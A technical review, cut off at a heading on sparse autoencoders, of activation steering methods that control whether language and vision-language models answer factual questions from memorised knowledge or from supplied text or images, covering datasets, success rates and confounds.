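# Activation steering of factual answers in language and vision-language models: methods, success rates and side effects

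## What activation steering is and which factual behaviour it controls

Activation steering changes a neural network's output by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The trained weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the steering stops. Researchers have used the technique on language models to shift sentiment, topic and honesty. They have also used it to control which source a factual answer follows when sources disagree: what the model memorised in training, the text in its prompt or, for models that accept pictures, the image.

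*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) put two kinds of question about colour to three open-weight vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. "What color is this strawberry?" is about the picture, so the right answer is blue if the strawberry has been recoloured blue. "What color are most strawberries?" is about strawberries in general, so the right answer is red whatever the picture shows. With recoloured pictures, the models answered the "this" question correctly 82 to 84% of the time. They answered the "most" question correctly 84 to 87% of the time with an ordinary picture but only 38 to 47% with a recoloured one, so the recoloured picture often displaced the usual colour, which the models could otherwise recall.

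A model may also make the opposite error and answer "yellow" when shown a blue banana, the opening example in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured how often the colour in the picture ended up scoring above the memorised colour in ten models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The share ranged from 58% for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 to 96% for LLaVA-OneVision and the largest Qwen2-VL. A useful control therefore has to work in both directions.

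### Memory, text and image as sources

Memorised knowledge, also called parametric knowledge, is information stored in a model's weights during training. Contextual evidence is information in the text of the prompt, and visual evidence is information in the image. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a text-only counterpart to the strawberry example, in which the prompt contains the claim that Paris is in England, followed by a question about where Paris is. Memorised knowledge supports the answer "France", which conflicts with the contextual evidence for "England".

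A conflict case is an input like this, where memorised knowledge and the supplied text or image support different answers. The prior answer is the one that memory supports ("red", "France"), and the evidence answer is the one that the text or image supports ("blue", "England"). A model's source choice is which of the two answers it gives.

### From tokens to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward block. An attention head copies information from the current and earlier token positions into the current one. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately.

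Every head and block adds its output at each token position to a running total for that position, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries what earlier layers have added to later ones. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

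To choose the next token, the model takes the final activation at the last position and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, this last step is linear, so the logit of a token t is a sum of separate contributions:

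logit(t) = (token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs) · u_t

Here the embedding is the vector the model started from at that position, and u_t is a fixed vector for token t. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the activation first. The formula shows why adding a vector to the residual stream can change an answer, since whatever part of that vector remains in the final sum changes the logits.

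In the LLaVA design for vision-language models, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, an image encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a learned projection maps those vectors into the space of word embeddings. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, likens the result to a short sequence of "visual words", which the model receives before the question. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compared eleven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. One of them, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, has no image tokens in its residual stream and instead gets image information through separate cross-attention layers. In every model tested, the evidence from the image reached the answer position between 53 and 74% of the way through the network. Intervening on the last token at an earlier layer therefore changes an activation that the image has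 barely affected.

### Adding a vector

The basic intervention is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h + αv

The activation h is the value the model computes at a given layer and position, v is the steering vector, and the strength α sets how much of v to add to h. The model then continues its computation with h' in place of h.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can reverse an answer. Suppose activations have only two entries and the vocabulary has only two words, "red" and "blue", with u_red = (1, 0) and u_blue = (0, 1). The activation at the answer position is h = (3, 1), so the logits are 3 for "red" and 1 for "blue". Let the steering vector be v = (−1, 1).

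| Strength α | h' | Logit of "red" | Logit of "blue" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | red, with probability 88% |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | blue, with probability 88% |

Vankadaru and DuTell track conflicts with what they call the margin, the logit of the image's answer minus the logit of the prior answer. In the example, the margin starts at −2 and each unit of α adds v · (u_blue − u_red) = 2, so any strength above 1 gives "blue". An input that favours red more strongly, such as h = (6, 1), starts at −5. Steering at the same strength, α = 2, raises its margin only to −1, so the answer stays "red".

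The toy example simplifies in two ways. First, researchers usually add the vector at a middle layer in practice, and the heads and blocks above it transform the altered activation non-linearly, so finding the effect requires running the model rather than computing a dot product. Second, the toy vector points towards the word "blue", which would not help with a picture of an orange elephant. A vector that controls source choice has to produce "blue" for the strawberry and "orange" for the elephant, so it must act on whatever selects between memory and evidence rather than on a particular colour.

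There is some evidence that such a direction exists. Minder and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B to follow or ignore the prompt's text when told to. In one layer of each model, they found a single direction along which the activation differs between the two cases. They report that changing the activation along this direction also controlled whether models of the same family without that training followed the text.

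Some methods replace the component of h along v instead of adding to it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), gives the formula for removing the component entirely: h' = h − (h · v / |v|²)v. In the toy example this yields (2, 2), a tie, because the whole preference for red lay along v. Setting the component to a nonzero value would favour one answer or the other.

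Both operations rest on the assumption that a model represents the property in question as a direction in activation space, called the linear representation hypothesis. Bartoszcze and colleagues judge that the weak form of this hypothesis, that some properties are linear, has much better support than the strong form, that all of them are. They cite internal representations of a board game's state as a counterexample to the strong form. Researchers therefore need to test in each model whether source choice is linear enough to steer.

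### Origins and neighbouring methods

The term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. For each chosen sentence, they used gradient descent to find a vector that made a frozen GPT-2 of 117 million parameters produce it. The model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle layers, but poorly when they added it at the input embeddings or just before the output. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained a vector without a search. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it during a later run. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, set out a wider programme of locating concepts such as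 honesty in a model's activations and then changing them. More recently, Golovanevsky and colleagues applied steering vectors to pictures that contradict a model's memory, and knew of no earlier work that had done so. They obtain v by averaging the difference between activations under "this" and "most" questions.

An instruction changes the text a model receives without modifying its computation. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training on examples. Fact editing also changes weights, but to alter one stored association, such as the colour of strawberries. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that such an edit would not settle whether the model answers from stored knowledge or from an image, since a model edited to give blue as the colour of strawberries could still answer "red" when shown a photograph of a red one.

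### Patching and the logit lens

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to test whether it causes a difference in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to save the model's activations on a source input, run the model on a second input while overwriting one activation with the saved copy, and compare the output with those of the two unpatched runs. Repeating this across layers and components shows which of them carry the difference. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters, using the same picture of the blue strawberry in both runs and changing only the question. They score a patch as R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target), where Δ is the logit of "red" minus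 the logit of "blue" and the target run is the one that receives the copy. If Δ is −2 in the target run, 3 in the source run and 0.5 after the patch, then R = 0.5, meaning the patch carried half of the difference.

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two runs, which probably explains why two studies seem to disagree about the last token position. Lietzow and colleagues changed the top answer in half or more of their cases by patching that position alone, provided the patch came late enough in the network. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that last-token patches flipped 0 to 1% of answers, while patches across all positions flipped 60 to 84%, with image tokens accounting for almost all of the effect. They varied the picture, copying activations from a yellow-banana run into a blue-banana run, so their experiment traces where the model carries the colour information. The experiment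 by Lietzow and colleagues traces where the question begins to determine which source the model uses. Patch depth may also contribute, if Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched before the colour information had reached the last position. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that an activation sufficient to restore a behaviour need not be necessary for it.

The logit lens gives a provisional answer from a middle layer by applying the model's final normalisation and output step directly to that layer's activation. Golovanevsky and colleagues, who call the method early decoding, applied it to "most" questions paired with recoloured pictures. In LLaVA-Next, the probability of the memorised colour often rose in the middle-to-late layers and then fell below that of the pictured colour near the end. The more probable of the two colours switched at least once on 58% of colour items in that model, compared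 with 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. The logit lens can be uninformative at some layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which it yields nothing interpretable before layer 21. The method is also purely observational, so a switch between the two colours suggests a layer to try steering but does not establish that that layer determines the answer.

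### Choosing a source and being correct

Steering can change which source an answer follows, but it does not identify which source is right. Steering a model towards the image makes it answer "blue" to both strawberry questions, which is correct for "this" strawberry but wrong for "most" strawberries. Steering it towards memory reverses which answer is wrong. A method can therefore have a high steering success rate and still produce many wrong answers.

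The same holds for text. Minder and colleagues note that a model should follow its prompt when its memory is out of date and follow its memory when the prompt contains misinformation. They describe a user who asks for the main argument of an opinion article and then for criticisms of it. The model should rely closely on the article for the first request and draw on outside knowledge for the second, so the right setting changes within one conversation. The steering vector contains no check on whether a document is accurate or a photograph is genuine, so a person or a separate system has to choose the setting.

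Steering also cannot supply evidence that never reached the model. Information about colour often does reach it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on activations from a tenth of the way through the network, and these recovered the pictured colour about equally well whether or not the model went on to report it. However, in the seven models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested with blur applied at a fixed input size, the heaviest blur cut the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points. Steering such a model towards the image might make it more willing to name a colour other than red, but it could not restore the detail that the blur removed.

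## Building test cases in which memory and evidence disagree

To find out whether steering changes a model's source choice, researchers need conflict cases in which the model could have given either answer. If a model never learned that strawberries are red, its answer of "blue" says little about how it weighs memory against the picture. The same goes for an answer of "red" from a model that cannot make out the colour in front of it. The procedure runs as follows:

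1. Ask the question without the evidence and keep the facts that the model gets right.
2. Make a picture or a text that contradicts each fact.
3. Ask about the picture or text directly and keep the cases that the model reads correctly.
4. Set some cases aside for computing the steering vector and use different ones to test it.

Published studies often skip or merge some of these steps, and this affects what their percentages mean.

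### Checking what the model remembers

The cleanest way to check that memory and evidence disagree is to test the model without the evidence. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this with WHOOPS-AHA!, a dataset built from an existing collection of 500 pictures of implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence, here "The wolf is howling at the", with some endings that fit common sense and others that fit the picture. Given only the sentence, LLaVA-NeXT-7B assigned "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma3-12B assigned it 100%. Adding the picture cut these to 17% and 0.02% and raised "sun" to 26% and 44%. The researchers dropped items where a model already rated the picture's ending as more likely without seeing the picture, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma3-12B.

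To build Visual CounterFact, the dataset behind the blue strawberry, Golovanevsky and colleagues started from a psychology study in which participants listed the attributes of common objects. They kept an object if at least 30% of participants named a particular colour for it. They then asked GPT-4o for the typical colours of objects in two image-recognition datasets. This establishes that people widely know strawberries are red, but a given model may have learned some of the facts poorly. The high accuracy on "most" questions with an ordinary picture only partly substitutes for a text-only check, because that picture shows a red strawberry and a model could get the answer from it.

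### Altering the picture

For the colour half of Visual CounterFact, Golovanevsky and colleagues collected photographs of each object on a white background and had GPT-4o rate three candidates for correctness and realism. The final set has 575 objects, 218 of them animals. To pick a false colour, they asked LLaVA-Next for the object's colour and drew at random from the five common colours it ranked as least likely, avoiding near neighbours such as orange for red. They then outlined the object with a segmentation model and changed its hue but not its saturation or brightness, so it kept its texture and shading. Because the false colours come from LLaVA-Next's ranking, the conflict between memory and image may be somewhat stronger for that model than for the others.

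For the size half of the dataset, GPT-4o estimated each object's height and width, and the researchers paired objects whose height times width differed by at least a factor of 10. A squirrel is larger than a cherry and smaller than an alligator, so it yields two false pictures, one with a cherry larger than a squirrel and one with a squirrel larger than an alligator. The object that should be smaller fills 250 by 250 pixels, and the other fills 80 by 80. Both touch a dashed baseline so that the small one does not look farther away. This half has 877 altered pictures. Every altered picture in the dataset has an ordinary counterpart, for a total of 2,904 images.

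Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, assembled a broader benchmark, WhatIfVis, with 3,049 examples. They took pictures from Visual CounterFact and four other benchmarks and made more with an image-editing model. The examples cover five kinds of fact:

- spatial-temporal facts, such as the Eiffel Tower standing in a desert
- colour
- count, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs
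- size
- weight, such as a pencil and a basketball on a balance scale

Two annotators checked the pictures and kept a generated one only if both gave it the top mark for matching its description. For borrowed pictures, both had to agree that the question had one answer with the picture and a different one without it. Each example also comes with a sentence asserting what the picture shows, so researchers can present the same false fact as an image or as text.

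Edited images may contain traces of the editing software, and a vector computed by contrasting them with untouched photographs could pick up those traces along with the false fact. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a remedy in which the image model also regenerates the ordinary pictures, leaving the fact they show unchanged. It also reports that unambiguous counterfactual images are hard to generate. Golovanevsky and colleagues avoid the problem of editing traces by using the same altered picture with both of the questions they contrast.

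### Contradicting memory in text

The simplest method for text is to swap a name. NQSwap starts from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries paired with Wikipedia passages, and replaces the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. The rest of the passage stays the same, so it may still contain clues to the original answer.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, generated short contexts from scratch. They took facts from 27 relations, such as the continent a place is on or the city where a person died, and sampled 150 entities for each. They then replaced the true answer with a false one, either of the same kind (the Americas for Antarctica) or of a different kind (Dublin for Antarctica). A language model wrote two sentences of 12 to 16 words for each false answer. One, the relevant sentence, states the false fact, for example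 that Elkhorn Ridge is on the continent of the Americas. The other, the irrelevant sentence, mentions the false answer in an unrelated remark, such as one about heirloom seeds from the Americas. The dataset has 7,642 data points, and the researchers computed their steering vector by contrasting the two kinds of sentence.

The relevant and irrelevant sentences match in length and style, but only the relevant ones name Elkhorn Ridge. The contrast between them may therefore partly capture whether the text mentions the subject of the question, not just whether it is relevant.

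Farahani and colleagues test steering towards the context with vague sentences such as "Official logs include the Americas entry", and they count a success when the model answers "Americas". Such a sentence does not support the claim that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas, so this is not a conflict case in the sense used here. It tests whether steering can make a model copy a name from its prompt, which is a cruder behaviour than following evidence. Their tests in the other direction do use a real conflict, since the context states the false fact outright.

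In *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, Jia, Du and colleagues present MMKC-Bench, a dataset of 1,593 items that combine pictures and text. One item labels a photograph of the Sydney Opera House "Eiffel Tower", and another gives a false birth year for a person in a photograph. The researchers first ask each model the question without the false description and treat the response as its prior answer. Because the prior answer can be wrong, the results can measure which source a model follows but not how accurate it is.

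### What unsteered models answer

The three models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested usually answered "this" questions, which ask about the object in the picture, correctly. They were right 82 to 94% of the time for resized objects and more than 80% of the time for recoloured ones. Most of the colour errors were disagreements over shade, such as gold versus orange.

Models answer questions about objects in general much less accurately when the picture contradicts the true answer. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the colour experiment on five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters, rewording the question as "What color is a strawberry usually?" The table shows how often each model gave the generally true answer.

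| Study | Model | Question | Ordinary picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | LLaVA-Next 7B | colour, "most" | 84% | 38% |
| | Janus-Pro 7B | colour, "most" | 85% | 43% |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | colour, "most" | 87% | 47% |
| | LLaVA-Next 7B | size, "most" | 90% | 32% |
| | Qwen2-VL 7B | size, "most" | 97% | 23% |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | colour, "usually" | 95% | 18% |
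| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | colour, "usually" | 96% | 56% |
| | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | colour, "usually" | 95% | 22% |
| | PaliGemma 2 3B | colour, "usually" | 92% | 32% |
| | PaliGemma 2 10B | colour, "usually" | 93% | 45% |

A size question offers two objects, so guessing would be right about half the time. Qwen2-VL's 23% is well below that, which suggests the model was answering from the picture rather than at random. In both model families that Lietzow and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model answered with the general fact more often. Wording may also matter. LLaVA-Next scored 38% with the word "most" and 22% with "usually", although the two studies did not use identical sets of pictures.

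The size results need more caution than the colour results. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues put the colour question to three models in eight phrasings, and the models gave the same answer about 94% of the time. When they changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement dropped to between 48 and 54%, close to chance. They interpret this as a sign that the models were reacting to a keyword rather than comparing the objects. A test set with only "Which is bigger?" questions would not reveal this problem, and a steering vector could score well on it without affecting any real comparison of sizes.

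WhatIfVis pairs pictures with matching sentences, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared. Li and colleagues explicitly told six open models of up to 9 billion parameters either to consider only the evidence or to ignore it. When told to consider only the evidence, the models followed it 74% of the time if it was a sentence and 46% if it was a picture. When told to ignore it, they did so about 69% of the time in both forms. The 46% is far below the accuracies on "this" questions, probably because WhatIfVis includes harder attributes such as count and weight. Li and colleagues treat the text figure as an upper bound, since the sentence states the answer outright.

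On MMKC-Bench, Jia and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that on average they kept their original answer more often than they adopted the false description. These conflicts differ from those in the recoloured pictures, where the results seem to point the other way. In the Opera House example, the photograph supports the model's original answer, so the false text contradicts both the image and the model's memory. The models gave up their original answers more readily on facts that a photograph does not show, such as a birth year. Whether a model favours memory or evidence therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers built the conflict.

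### Evidence that the model saw but did not use

A model that says a five-legged horse in an image has four legs may have failed to detect the extra leg, or it may have detected the leg and answered from memory anyway. Steering the model to rely on the image rather than memory can help only in the second case.

Li and colleagues tested this by training a separate network to reconstruct images from the activations of three frozen models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B), taken at the image-token positions after the final layer. They trained the network only on real-world photographs so that it would not learn to add unusual numbers of legs by itself. They then gave it activations from altered pictures of animals, on which all three models had answered questions with near-zero accuracy. Two annotators found the altered number of legs in 93 to 98% of the reconstructed animals, although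 fine texture came out softer.

This is strong evidence that the leg count remained at the image positions through the whole network, where attention heads could have copied it. It is weaker evidence that the count reached the position where the model produces its answer, because no later layer reads the final activations at the image positions.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used classifiers, called probes, to identify the pictured colour from the early layers of seven models. The probes' AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. In InternVL2, it was 0.961 for wrong answers and 0.958 for right ones, and the difference was no more than 0.022 in any model.

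Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's activations for the altered and ordinary versions of a picture. If poor perception caused the wrong answers, this distance should be smaller when the model answers wrongly. Across ten models, the average distance for right answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance for wrong ones, with no consistent direction. Using the distance to predict whether a particular answer would follow the picture gave an AUC of 0.528, barely better than guessing. They acknowledge that the probes may rely on features that are only correlated with the colour. A probe might, for example, detect that a banana looks unnatural without representing that it is blue.

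Models also make the opposite error. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model is shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image, but still answers "red" when asked for the rind's main colour. A weak visual signal would not explain this error. Together, these results make it likely that most failures on coarse attributes, such as colour and number of legs, arise after the model has encoded the picture. This conclusion does not extend to fine textures and small objects, which image encoders tend to discard, according to earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues.

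### Filtering and splitting the cases

Testing whether a model both remembers the usual fact and reads the picture correctly can remove most of a dataset. Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures for which the model gave the pictured colour when asked about the picture and the usual colour when asked about the object in general. This filter kept 73 of 467 recoloured pictures for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 80 for LLaVA-NeXT and 212 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. It suits their aim of tracing how a model switches between memory and the picture, but it selects cases in which the model already switches when asked.

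Steering will tend to look more successful on such cases than on the full set. Suppose a vector worked on 90% of the 73 cases that passed the filter and on 30% of the 394 that did not. A study of only the filtered cases would report 90%, but the rate over all 467 pictures would be 39%. The smaller sample also makes the figure less precise. A measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 73 cases, compared with 4 or 5 points with 467.

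Golovanevsky and colleagues filter in the opposite direction. They apply their vectors only to inputs that the model gets wrong without steering, so the unsteered score is 0% by construction. Their flip rates therefore measure how often steering corrects a wrong answer, but not how often it would make a right answer wrong. When they steer towards memory, they use inputs that Lietzow and colleagues would have excluded. Farahani and colleagues instead keep facts for which the model can produce both the true answer and the false one, depending on the context. These differences make percentages hard to compare, even between studies that share a dataset. The number of cases in the dataset also varies. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use 493 colour cases and 727 size cases from Visual CounterFact, rather than 575 and 877.

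The last step is to separate the cases that produce the vector from those that test it. Golovanevsky and colleagues average over the pairs in Visual CounterFact and describe no held-out portion. Each colour case contributes only about 1/575 of the average, so any inflation from testing on the same cases is probably small. The larger worry is that the vector may depend on a quirk of the dataset, such as its white backgrounds, which a random split would not reveal either. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed their vectors from 200 colour cases and tested them on the other 293. However, they report the best of five layers on those 293 cases and mention no separate set for choosing the layer, which may inflate the results slightly.

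For size comparisons, a random split can also put the same object in both halves, because most objects appear in more than one pair. The squirrel could be paired with a cherry in the training half and with an alligator in the test half. Splitting by object would prevent this.

Stricter designs change the data source or the kind of fact between training and testing. Farahani and colleagues compute their vector from sentences they generated and test it on questions from two other datasets, PopQA and EntityQuestions, using new templates for the context. Li and colleagues learn theirs from spatial-temporal examples alone, tune its strength on a separate validation set, and test it on colour, size, count and weight as well. Their spatial-temporal training and test pictures come from somewhat different mixes of sources, although the VLind-Bench benchmark is a main source for both. A vector that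 still works under these conditions is more likely to act on the choice between memory and evidence in general than on the particular objects or pictures used to produce it.

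## Computing a steering direction

Most methods find a steering direction by comparing two sets of runs. In one set, the model answers from the evidence, or is prompted to, and in the other it answers from memory. The two sets nearly always differ in something besides the source used, such as the wording of the question, the picture, or the words the model is about to produce. The direction can include this confound, and steering may then change answers because of it rather than by changing which source the model uses.

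### Subtracting one question from another

Golovanevsky and colleagues call their method Pixels Versus Priors (PvP). It computes a vector as follows:

1. Show the model an altered picture, such as the blue strawberry, and ask "What color is this strawberry?" Record the activation at the last text token in every layer.
2. Show the same picture, ask "What color are most strawberries?" and record the same activations.
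3. Subtract the "most" activation from the "this" activation.
4. Average the differences over all D altered pictures.

For layer l, this gives

v_l = (1/D) Σ_i (h_l,i^this − h_l,i^most)

Adding v_l to the last token's activation steers the model towards the image, and subtracting it steers towards memory. PvP does this in several consecutive layers, each with its own vector. The formula has no separate strength term, so α is in effect 1 or −1. Computing the colour vectors takes two forward passes for each of the 575 recoloured pictures, or 1,150 in total, and no training.

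It helps to write the difference for one object as three parts:

h_i^this − h_i^most = s + w + e_i

Here s comes from source choice, w from the change in wording, and e_i from anything peculiar to object i. Averaging over 575 objects shrinks e_i by a factor of about 24, the square root of 575, but leaves w unchanged, because every pair changes the wording in the same way, from "is this" with a singular noun to "are most" with a plural one. The vector may therefore partly represent "the question is about one object". It could then work well on questions of this form and poorly on a request like "Name the colour of the fruit".

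The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because the models got more than half of the "most" questions wrong when the picture was recoloured. In many of those pairs, the model was probably going to answer with the pictured colour in both runs, so the difference between the runs reflects what the question asked more than which source the model used.

Some evidence suggests that the vector does more than imitate a reworded question. On colour questions, changing "most" to "this" raised LLaVA-Next's attention to image tokens by 13%, while adding the vector raised it to 40%, a much larger effect. This fits the idea that the vector makes attention heads draw more on the image. However, PvP adds a vector at several layers in a row, and the shifts accumulate in the residual stream, so the vector could simply have the same effect as rewording, only stronger.

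The steering vector may also capture a preference for certain answer words, because some colours may be more common as pictured colours than as usual ones. Suppose blue is the pictured colour in 20% of cases but the usual colour in only 2%. The average difference would then favour the word "blue", and adding it would make "blue" more likely whatever the picture shows. Steering on objects that are usually blue but pictured in red or brown can test for this. If the vector controls whether the model answers from the picture or from memory, the model should switch from "blue" to the pictured colour.

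### Subtracting one picture from another

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues keep the question fixed and change the picture instead. Their vector is the mean activation for altered pictures minus the mean for ordinary ones:

d = mean(h^altered) − mean(h^ordinary)

They add αd at every token position, since they found that adding it at the last token alone had no effect.

The formula resembles the PvP formula, but the vector captures something different. A model that answers "blue" for a blue banana and "yellow" for a yellow one may be following the image both times. With the ordinary picture, memory and image support the same answer, so there is no way to tell which source the model used. Only the pictures reliably differ between the two sets, so the vector probably represents whatever the altered pictures have in common, such as an unnatural colour, the most frequent false colours and any traces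 of editing. Adding it may still help by strengthening a signal that is slightly too weak to override memory, but there is little reason to expect it to control which source the model uses.

The results fit this interpretation. On 293 test cases, LLaVA-v1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL (7 to 8 billion parameters) answered 84 to 88% correctly without steering, and steering added 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points. For Qwen2-VL, it corrected 11 of about 34 wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. PvP, steering the same model towards the image, flipped 94% of the wrong colour answers it targeted. The studies also differ in where they intervene and how they select test inputs, so the choice of contrast may not explain the whole gap.

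### Learning a single direction

Minder and colleagues train a direction to change the answer, whereas averaging takes whatever direction the contrast produces. The two prompts in each of their pairs contain the same false text and question, and differ only in the instruction, which is either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context".

Untuned models do not follow these instructions reliably, which would leave few usable pairs, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on 2,048 examples before looking for a direction. The examples come from a dataset that combines Wikipedia facts covering 23 relations, such as a country's capital, with language-model-written paragraphs that assert a false answer. The researchers then used activation patching to choose a layer (layer 16 in Llama-3.1 8B).

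The direction is a vector u of length 1. The matrix P = uuᵀ projects any activation onto it, so Ph is the part of h that lies along u, and (I − P)h is everything else. The size of the part along u is the dot product u · h. Training works like this:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt with one instruction (the source run) and save its last-token activation h_s.
2. Run it on the matching prompt with the opposite instruction (the target run), giving h_t.
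3. Replace only the part of h_t along u: h̃ = (I − P)h_t + Ph_s.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how much probability they give to the source run's answer.
5. Adjust u to raise that probability, leaving the model's weights frozen.

If the source prompt says to ignore the claim that London is the capital of France and the target prompt says to follow it, a good u makes the target run answer "Paris". The training set includes swaps in both directions and is limited to pairs that the fine-tuned model answers correctly under both instructions.

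Once training is done, the source run is no longer necessary. Steering sets, or clamps, the component along u to a constant c:

h̃ = (I − P)h + cu

For Llama, Minder and colleagues used a validation set to choose c = 6 to follow the text and c = −6 to follow memory. For Mistral the values were −5 and 5, and for Gemma-2 they were 150 and −100. The sign of c is arbitrary because u and −u give the same P. The much larger values for Gemma-2 probably reflect larger activations in that model.

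With the instruction removed from the prompt, clamping a single number at one layer gave the fine-tuned Llama a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the instruction. Without an instruction, the prompt is identical in both settings, so a direction with no effect would score 0%.

The direction u cannot succeed by favouring particular words, because the answers vary from pair to pair and each can be on either side of the swap. But the instructions differ in wording, and u might partly represent obeying an instruction. Minder and colleagues leave open whether it affects instruction-following more generally. It might also represent copying, because both fine-tuning and clamping worked better when the text stated the answer outright, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when it changed only one step of the calculation, as in "5+1 = 8".

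### Adding and clamping compared

A small example shows how clamping differs from adding. Let u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and suppose the later layers produce the evidence answer whenever the component along u is above 3. Input A has h = (1, −7), so its component is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−7) = −5. Input B has h = (2, 1), so its component is 2. Both components are below 3, so without steering the model gives the prior answer for both inputs.

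| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before steering | (1, −7) | (2, 1) |
| Component along u | −5 | 2 |
| After adding 6u | (4.6, −2.2) | (5.6, 5.8) |
| New component | 1: prior answer | 8: evidence answer |
| After clamping to 6 | (7.6, 1.8) | (4.4, 4.2) |
| New component | 6: evidence answer | 6: evidence answer |

Adding moves both inputs by the same amount, which is too little for A. A strength of 10 would bring A to 5 but would also push B to 12, perhaps well outside the range the model normally produces. Clamping moves A by 11 and B by 4, so both end at the same value. Neither operation changes the part of the activation perpendicular to u.

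Clamping has drawbacks too. It erases differences between inputs in how strongly the model favoured one source, even where that preference was justified. It also relies more heavily on u being the right direction, because it removes any other information along u. The method for finding a direction can be chosen separately from the method for applying it. For example, one could clamp along a PvP vector after scaling it to length 1, or add a learned u.

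### Why the direction works in the original model

Minder and colleagues also clamped u in models without the fine-tuning. The original instruction-tuned Llama reached a pair accuracy of 73% with no examples in the prompt, well above its accuracy with written instructions. The base model, which has had no instruction training, scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples it scored higher under steering than the fine-tuned model did.

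They suggest that later layers in the original model already use this direction to choose between text and memory, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches earlier layers to set it correctly. As evidence, they measured how much the component along u differed between the two instructions, across versions of Llama with different training and prompts. This difference had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy. In versions that were bad at the task, the instruction barely changed the component, although clamping it by hand still worked in some of them. Steering was relatively ineffective in the fine-tuned base model, perhaps because its weights differed most from those of the model used to compute u.

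Li and colleagues applied the same method to pictures, using six vision-language models of up to 9 billion parameters. They learned u in fine-tuned versions and clamped it in the originals. Average pair accuracy was 14.7% for the original models with written instructions, 37.7% with clamping and no instruction, and 52.7% for the fine-tuned models with instructions. A random direction scored 5.9%. This low score may simply reflect a missing instruction, because a direction that did nothing would score close to 0% if the random-direction test also left the instruction out. Li and colleagues instead take the score as a sign that a random direction disrupts the model.

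The 37.7% pair accuracy is modest. This version of the metric only requires the right answer to be more probable than the wrong one under each setting, so independent coin flips would score 25%. But the large difference from the random direction shows that the effect is specific to the trained direction.

Minder and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the ability was already present in the original model. Li and colleagues claim only that the trade-off between image and memory can be reached along a learned vector. The evidence supports a position between these two. Clamping leaves the original model's later layers unchanged, so they must already respond to u. This does not show that the original model normally uses u to choose a source, because training searches for any direction that changes the answer and could find one that ordinary inputs rarely activate.

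### Selecting features with a sparse autoencoder

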